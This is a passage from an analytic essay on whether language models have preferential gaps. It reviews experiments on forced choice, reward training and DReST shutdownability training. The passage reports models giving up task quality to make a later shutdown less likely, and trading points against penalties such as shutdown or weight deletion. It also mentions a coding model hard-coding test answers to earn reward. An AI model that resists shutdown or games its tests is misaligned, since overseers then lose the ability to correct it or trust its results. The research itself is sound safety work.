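for every ordering of the options. Taking A+, A and B in that order gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which just meets the limit, and the other orderings pass too. The 36 sets that fit a single ranking could therefore contain gaps. In 28 of them the model did not follow the ranking decisively on every pair, but weak preferences, ties and uncertainty would have the same effect.

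The prompt required Gemini to answer with only a number, so the low probability it gave words such as "Both" or "Neither", at most 0.074 percent, isn't evidence that it always had a preference.

Option order explains part of the results. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the scenarios, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second-least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results stayed the same at only three of the six severity levels.

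Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over severity and order, the averages for four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test, though Gemini had failed it in all 12 separate sets. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model has no term for order or wording, so some of its rankings may also reflect how the question was put, although their separate test shows that order can't explain every inconsistency.

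### Improvements in small steps

If researchers gradually improve one of two options, a chooser with a complete ranking should switch to that option as soon as it ranks above the other, while a chooser with a preferential gap should prefer neither over a range of improvements. Two experiments varied options this way, though neither was designed to find such a range.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The prompt didn't say how much risk to take, so the choices reflect each model's default attitude. The models had to answer with a single token naming an option. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values an investment at

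$$V=\mu-\beta R$$

where μ is the expected return, R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. One of their examples offers a 5 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or a 12 percent return with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A model with β of about 1.67 would find these exactly equal, and any other β would make one of them better. Every value of β gives a complete ranking, so estimating β cannot reveal a gap. Wang has the same complaint about studies that borrow methods from economics, which assume from the start that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent.

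The study's "completeness" test measures the probability that the model answers with one of the listed labels. The name is misleading, because a model that answered "A" or "B" by coin flip every time would get a perfect score.

The continuity test is closer to a test for preferential gaps. Buchanan and Foster move in steps from an investment that the model ranks below a reference investment to one that it ranks above the reference. They check whether the probability that the model chooses the investment at each step over the reference crosses 50 percent. The models passed this test perfectly or almost perfectly. But the test records only that the probability crossed 50 percent, so it doesn't distinguish a sharp switch from a long flat stretch. The probabilities at each step could show which one occurred.

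The models also ranked investments consistently and avoided those that were worse on both risk and return. They did worse when an option changed position in the menu, or when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. These changes altered the strength of a model's preference more than its direction, so they affected choices mainly near indifference, which is where the small-improvement test applies. If adding A to a menu of A+ and B makes A+ look better by contrast, the assistant's choices could violate the weak axiom even if it has no preferential gap.

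For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the token scores directly, so random sampling can't explain these effects. For closed models, they had to estimate the scores from repeated replies. They also showed that further training could give an open model a chosen level of risk aversion, which suggests that developers can train in a definite preference where they want one.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the size of a penalty instead. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a game in which they had to answer 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as human oversight, shutdown or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights. The penalty's severity ran from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The study collected 50 answers at each level.

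This was another forced choice. It was meant to test the models' own preferences, but the prompt also told them to maximize points, so the answers mix preferences with obedience. A model that takes the 3 points whatever the penalty may be following the instruction, or it may rank points above everything else. Mikaelson and colleagues would classify it as showing "no trade-off", but a complete ranking would fit its choices perfectly.

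Their abstract reports meaningful coherence in 10.4 percent of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, but their introduction gives 8.3 percent. The abstract is right, because the detailed results list five such combinations, one in which behavior changed gradually and four in which it switched at a threshold. The lower figure matches the four threshold cases alone. The results classify another 17 combinations as "weak" and 26 as "no trade-off".

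Noise could easily have lowered the number of coherent cases. GPT-4o's rate of choosing its main option varied by 90 percentage points as the restriction on its capabilities became more severe. Mikaelson and colleagues still called the trade-off weak because the rate didn't change steadily in one direction. With 50 answers per level, the measured rates at two neighboring levels with the same true rate of 50% would typically differ by about 10 points by chance, and one difference in the wrong direction is enough to break the required pattern.

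The answer 3 always came last and carried the penalty, so the design can't fully separate an aversion to the penalty from a response to the digit or its position. The trials at severity 0 help by showing how often a model chose 3 when there was no penalty to avoid. In the only gradual case, Gemini 2.5 Pro facing restricted capabilities, the prompt described the ends of the severity scale as "no shutdown time" and the longest shutdown imaginable, so it isn't clear whether the model was responding to restricted capabilities or to shutdown.

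Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided penalties only to protect their chances of earning more points later, by telling the models that it was the final round. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they took as partial support for that explanation. But the estimated effect fell only from 0.20 to 0.16, and they collected 10 answers per level instead of 50. The smaller sample may account for most of the change.

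None of this identifies a gap, even where a model's behavior was unstable. The researchers estimated where a model would switch by fitting a curve with a constant slope on the log-odds scale, so a flat stretch in the middle would not stand out.

### Recognizing that a preference is missing

The simplest remedy for a forced choice is to let the model answer that it can't rank the options. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) provides evidence on how models use such an answer, though it studies reasoning about preferences given in the prompt, not the models' own. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b received lists of preferences and answered questions, only some of which the lists settled. Each model answered every type of question 30 times.

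Some questions were about bundles of items. For example, someone ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst, and the question is whether they would rather have a and d or b and c. The first bundle has both the best item and the worst, so the ranking doesn't determine which bundle they prefer. All four models nearly always favored the bundle with the best item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. In effect, they applied a lexicographic rule that the person had never endorsed.

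Models also had trouble with partial rankings. If a list ranks A+ above A but connects neither to B, it doesn't settle whether A+ beats B. Hosseini and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often rejected such lists as badly specified or used makeshift rules to reach a verdict. One rule was to count how many options each option beats, which would favor A+ over B because A+ beats one option and B beats none. Bradley-Terry fitting produced the same false preference from the reviewers' verdicts, but here the model reaches it by reasoning about the list. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b made the opposite mistake. They stopped searching too early and reported that options were incomparable when the list did connect them.

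Models answered the main questions in this study in their own words, so they weren't forced to choose. Their accuracy was still much lower on unsettled questions than on settled ones, and close to zero in several settings. The order of answer options can't explain that result, since the questions had no answer options. Noise is also a poor explanation, because models made the same assumptions repeatedly. Even when Hosseini and colleagues accepted answers that openly stated an assumption, the difference in accuracy hardly changed. Letting the models write code didn't help with the bundles either, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

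Models recognized unsettled questions more often in a multiple-choice format that included "not enough information" as an answer. But in the questions about partial rankings, the same format led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the list settled the matter. A model may therefore decline to rank A and B because that answer is offered, or rank them because it fails to detect that it has no grounds to. These questions were also about missing information. "Not enough information" would fit a model that is uncertain about the location record, but the reviewers had all the information they wanted and still could not rank the options.

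### What a direct test would need

Wang writes that no study had shown a language model identifying options as incomparable. The five experiments above do not show this either, because none was designed to improve one option slightly and then compare the new version with both the original and a rival.

Some of their materials would suit such a test, since the sacrifice task includes people of the same type who differ only in whether they are crossing legally. Suppose a model nearly always sacrifices an executive who crosses illegally rather than one who crosses legally, but splits evenly when choosing between either executive and an elderly man. Those choices would show the pattern of a preferential gap, with the illegal crossing as the irrelevant detail.

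For the location record, researchers could start with a version of the request where the assistant chooses A and B about equally often in each presentation order, not just on average across orders. They could then look for an improvement that makes A+ beat A about 95 percent of the time. If one score explains the assistant's choices, A+ should also beat B about 95 percent of the time. With 200 answers per comparison, the standard error near an even split is about 3.5 percentage points, so researchers could easily tell 95 percent from 50. They should also improve B similarly, since a gap should persist after a small improvement to either option.

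A result near 50 percent would rule out a tie with independent noise, but not the assistant in the last row of the earlier table, whose noise affects both releases together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with correlated noise in their own data. Testing larger improvements would help distinguish this kind of noise from a gap. If noise is obscuring a small advantage of 0.1, doubling the advantage three times should raise A+'s share against B from 52 percent to 55, then 60, then 69. With a simple gap, the share would stay at 50 percent until the improvement was big enough for the assistant to prefer A+ to B, then jump.

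Wang's ensemble with two reward models would produce that jump, because either both models score A+ higher or they disagree. An ensemble with many models, each of which sometimes decides the reply, would produce a gradual rise as more of them scored A+ higher. Its choices could look just like those of an assistant with a single score and correlated noise. Researchers would then have to look inside the network to see whether one score or several had produced the choices.

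## Whether the training score becomes the policy's own measure of value

A reward model scores every response on one scale, but developers stop using it after training. The policy may have learned to estimate the score and choose by that estimate. It may instead have learned many separate habits that happened to score well, none of which involves weighing privacy against rescue. The policy's choices alone often can't show which it learned, so it helps to know how rewards change a network and what researchers have managed to train with them.

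### What a reward does to the parameters

RLHF usually relies on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the policy gives a response y and the algorithm changes the parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient is again the direction that makes y more likely, A is the response's advantage, and η is a learning rate that developers choose. The score therefore affects only how far the parameters move and whether y becomes more or less likely.

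Suppose the assistant gives each of the three replies to the rescuers a third of the time, and the trimmed release (A+) has an advantage of 0.76. In a toy policy with one adjustable number per reply, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the number for A+ by 0.051 and lowers the other two by 0.025. An advantage of 0.38 with a learning rate of 0.2 would make the same change. The new parameters alone don't show which advantage produced them, so an update need not leave a copy of the score in the network.

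A whole training run leaves information about the training scores in the policy, because the best policy's implicit reward preserves the differences between those scores. But the assistant can have that policy's probabilities without computing a score for any reply.

### Habits or a learned score

Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues from this, more generally, that policy-gradient training will not make reward what agents mainly value, because reward shapes a network's computations without giving the network a definition of what is good. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it preferred the reward to the pizza, even if it didn't represent reward explicitly or search for ways to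 get it.

Suppose the assistant's reward model overrates replies that cite a regulation. An assistant that habitually cited regulations would score well, but that alone would not make it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Better evidence would be that it dropped the habit as soon as it learned that the scoring had changed. Similarly, a coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program has learned a trick that earns reward, but it may or may not use the trick for the sake of the reward.

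The opposing argument is that long and varied training should favor a policy that estimates how the reward model would score each reply and gives the highest-scoring one, or at least a policy that chooses as if it did. Training keeps changes that raise the score. Many habits raise it on a narrow set of requests, but each fails somewhere on a wider set, and training corrects it. A policy that could estimate the scores would rarely need correcting.

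A network trained by a simple algorithm can itself learn to plan, so the algorithm's simplicity doesn't rule out a policy that adopts the training score as its own measure of value. If trained on many tasks, the network might learn to work out what earns reward in each new one and then pursue it. Some game-playing systems search through possible moves and compare estimates of how well each will turn out, so a score guides their choices directly. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

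I think Turner is right that a policy need not adopt the training score as its own measure of value, and the selection argument gives good reason to expect some policies to come close. Neither argument shows how close today's language models come.

A policy could also maximize a single number other than the training score. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which an agent learns some reward function that leads to the right behavior in every situation it met in training. The function is unconstrained in other situations, and every function that fits the training is equally likely. Thorstad objects that real agents learn general features, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

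This is a good objection to treating all the functions as equally likely. But learning general features doesn't require adding those features up. An assistant could recognize urgency and sensitivity in requests it had never seen, and still use a set of rules to decide what to do.

### Training a gap with a single number

If training on a number forced a policy to rank all its options, nobody could use a number to train a preferential gap. Elliott Thornley, Carissa Cullen and their collaborators have tried to do this because they want AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Several theorems suggest that agents with complete preferences will often have a reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown, so the researchers train agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, while still preferring better work to worse work within each length.

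Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Their reward is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same environment many times, with no way of telling one run from another. In run i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

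$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *a* is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant *λ* lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the longer one in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing the longer one a third time multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't tell which run it is in, so it has to choose between the lengths at random. Dividing by m means that collecting all the available coins earns the same at either length, however many coins each one offers.

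Two measures track the result. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

$$-\sum_l P(L=l)\,\log_2 P(L=l)$$

With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Thornley and colleagues offer a proof that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of runs has the maximum score on both measures. The result seems to need a limit on the number of runs. If an agent chooses the longer length with probability p and always collects everything, its expected reward over n runs is

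$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda^{-\frac{i-1}{2}}\Big[p\big(1-(1-\lambda)p\big)^{i-1}+(1-p)\big(1-(1-\lambda)(1-p)\big)^{i-1}\Big]$$

With λ at 0.9 and 32 runs, an even split earns 32.7 and a 30–70 split earns 30.6. With 64 runs, the even split earns 66.9 and the 30–70 split earns 67.6, because the reward for the less-chosen length keeps growing. The difference is small, and agents that Thornley and colleagues trained on series of 64 runs still ended up close to an even split.

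### What the trained agents did

Those first agents were very simple and moved around a small grid with three coins. A run ended after four steps unless the agent entered a cell that delayed shutdown by another four. Agents rewarded only for collecting coins scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, while DReST agents scored 0.99 and 0.90.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks, which they trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 grids with new designs. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The DReST agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, and 0.74 for usefulness with both. Agents trained on coins alone scored 0 for neutrality with both algorithms, and 0.67 for usefulness with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the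 training grids too closely.

They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and reported a neutrality of 0.97. They later found that some of their language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options. An October 2026 update, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports new experiments with four larger models, which reasoned briefly before choosing between options presented in random order.

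In a typical test prompt, the model must summarize a legal case and choose when it will be shut down. If shutdown comes after 60,000 steps, the model can deliver a summary that scores 3 or one that scores 1. If it comes after 100,000 steps, the two summaries score 6 and 4. A model that had learned the intended preferences would choose at random between the summaries that score 3 and 6, and never deliver the others. The table compares models trained with DReST to models trained on the task score alone. The last two columns come from a further test, described below, in which models could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

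| Model | Neutrality: task score | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: DReST | Paid for later shutdown: task score | Paid for later shutdown: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.998 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.990 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 94% | 75% |

The researchers estimated neutrality from eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly balanced model would average only about 0.90. gpt-oss-20b scored close to that average. Option order doesn't explain the results this time, because nearly all the randomness remained when the order stayed the same.

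### Whether the agents have a gap or a tie

If a model values two options equally, improving one should make the model prefer it. In the legal example, a model with the intended preferences still splits its choices even though the longer run offers twice the score, yet it always prefers a 6 to a 4 at the longer length. Because scores also vary between prompts, a model that ranked every combination of length and quality on one fixed scale would be evenly balanced on only a few prompts, and gpt-oss-20b's average is too high for that.

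This is good evidence of a gap, but it falls short of a full small-improvement test. For that, researchers would need to take one prompt, raise the longer run's score from 6 to 7, and check that the model still split evenly. Thornley and colleagues do argue from small improvements. In one grid, DReST agents preferred a long run with a coin worth 2 to a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, they chose at random between that short run and the worse long run. Together these choices fit a gap and rule out a tie, but each grid had its own agents.

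In another experiment, Thornley and colleagues varied the advantage of one length directly. They stopped dividing by m, fixed one coin's value at 1, and trained separate agents with the other coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89 percent of the time. Their definition counts this as lacking a preference, although an agent that preferred one length and chose noisily could do the same. For an agent to split its choices evenly regardless of what each length offers, the division by m is needed, because it trains the agent not to compare what the lengths offer.

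Thorstad criticizes this insensitivity. A DReST agent keeps choosing at random between shorter and longer runs however many more coins the longer run offers, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. This insensitivity also makes its gap more rigid than most human gaps. The reviewers of the location record might well agree on release if the improvement were large enough, but an ideal DReST agent would never treat a longer run as better because it offered more coins.

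The language models were less rigid when they faced gambles. Thornley argues that competent agents with no preference between runs of different lengths will not sacrifice anything to change the odds of shutdown, since that would be like deciding by coin flip and then giving something up to bias the coin. In one prompt, a model has a 35 percent chance of the longer run. It can raise this to 75 percent, but its summary will then score two points less at either length. Doing so raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximized its expected score would accept the lower scores, while one that had fully learned the intended preferences would refuse.

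DReST training made the models less likely to give up quality to change the odds of each length, but all four still did so most of the time. When the gain in expected score was small, the rate fell to between 45 and 73 percent. General randomness doesn't easily explain this, because it would push rates toward 50 percent but not below it, and Qwen3-14B fell from 71 to 45 percent and Granite from 76 to 48. The models also still changed the odds at least 95 percent of the time when doing so improved their work at one length without harming it at the other. Training on choices between guaranteed outcomes therefore carried over only partly to gambles. Most answers still fit a trade of quality for time, but the untrained models made this trade too, so it need not have come from reward training.

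### A number that depends on earlier choices

DReST gives the agent a single number each time it acts, but the number for a given outcome isn't fixed. A long run gets a lower reward if the agent has often chosen long runs before, and a coin gets a lower reward if a better one was available at the same run length. The experiments therefore count against the claim that training on one number at a time always produces a complete ranking of options, but not against the narrower claim that maximizing a fixed score for each option does.

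A defender of complete rankings can correctly reply that each whole series of runs has a fixed total reward, so any two series can be ranked by their totals. But this ranking only compares mixtures of short and long runs, and doesn't determine whether a short run is better than a long one.

An RLHF reward model usually scores each response without information about the policy's earlier choices. Its input does include the prompt, so when the prompt lists the options, it could give equal scores to the best reply that releases the record and the best reply that withholds it. But equal scores leave the reference policy's odds between those replies unchanged, so if the reference policy nearly always withholds the record, the trained policy will too. DReST, by contrast, penalizes repetition, which moves a policy that favors one option toward an even split.

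Developers could adapt DReST to the location record by treating release and withholding the way DReST treats the two lengths. If the reward worked as intended, the assistant would choose at random between A and B if those were the only options. If A+ were also available, it would choose at random between A+ and B and never choose A. These choices would match the reviewers' verdicts in both cases. But developers would first have to know that the gap lies between release and withholding, and they can't learn this from ordinary comparison data because raters have no way to report a gap.

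### Utilities in choices and activations

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looks for a common measure in models not trained to have gaps. It tests whether one consistent utility function can fit a model's choices across many scenarios, and reports that models become more coherent in this sense as they become more capable. It also derives utilities from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

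Later results limit what we can conclude from this coherence. The exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues estimated changed between writing tasks, and in the tests by Chawla and colleagues, several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. Forcing a model to choose can also hide cases where it has no ranking between the options.

A coherent utility function also doesn't have to come from the reward. *Utility Engineering* describes models' values as emerging without developers explicitly programming them. A utility function that researchers fit to a model's choices might reflect the text the model learned from, preference training, or both. Researchers could test this by fitting utilities before and after preference training and checking whether they move toward the reward model's scores.

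Activations might seem to offer more direct evidence. A common tool for reading them is a linear probe. For each outcome, researchers record the network's activations h, then look for weights w and a constant b such that

$$w\cdot h+b\approx u$$

where u is the utility they estimated from the model's choices. If the probe also predicts utilities for outcomes that the researchers left out, the activations contain the information needed to work out the utility. Testing on new outcomes is essential. With 5,000 activations and only 500 outcomes, some set of weights can usually fit any numbers at all, even random ones.

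But the probe may compute a total that the assistant never computes. The assistant that releases records to emergency services and withholds them from everyone else might store the gain in the chance of rescue and the number of personal details in two activations, so that it can mention them in its replies. A probe with weights of 1 and −10 on these activations would then output the gain minus 10 points per detail, although the assistant decides by who is asking. On requests where this total favors the assistant's decision, the probe would seem to have found the assistant's measure of value.

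Changing the activations is a better test than reading them. But pushing them in the direction of the probe's weights both raises the rescue figure and lowers the count of details. If the assistant then releases more records, it may be responding to only one of those changes. Researchers would have to alter the two separately, as in the earlier test for a common quantity.

### The comparison with evolution

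Human evolution is sometimes offered as evidence that selection on one quantity can produce agents with plural values. Roughly, natural selection favors genes whose carriers leave more surviving descendants, yet people care about friendship, fairness and music, and many use contraception. A process can therefore select on one quantity for a very long time without its products adopting that quantity as their measure of value. This refutes the claim that scalar training *must* turn the score into the policy's own measure.

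Human evolution shows that selection on a single measure can produce agents with plural values, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely that outcome is for a language model. Evolution gets little information from each life, whereas policy-gradient training can adjust the network's parameters after every batch of scored responses. Training may therefore fit a policy to its score much more closely than evolution fitted people to reproduction. A reward model learns from people's judgments of responses, so its score already reflects much of what they care about, while reproductive success isn't based on such judgments. Language models also learn from text by people with many different values before they receive any reward, so if a trained model has plural values, reward training may only have left them in place.

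The counterpart of a training score might also be a reward signal in the brain, since that is what changes a person's behavior during life. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx points out that theories of natural agents require reward to be both simple enough for innate signals to supply and what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. The analogy supports Turner's opponents if one thing meets both requirements, because people then value their own training signal, and it supports Turner if different things meet them.

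Having several values also doesn't mean having gaps between them. An animal that risked its life for a berry in one place and ignored an easy meal in another would tend to leave fewer descendants than one that traded food against danger more consistently. Selection could therefore produce several drives with fairly stable trade-offs between them. People would be evidence that scalar selection leaves gaps only if their hard choices were shown to involve real gaps, and not just missing facts or vague standards.
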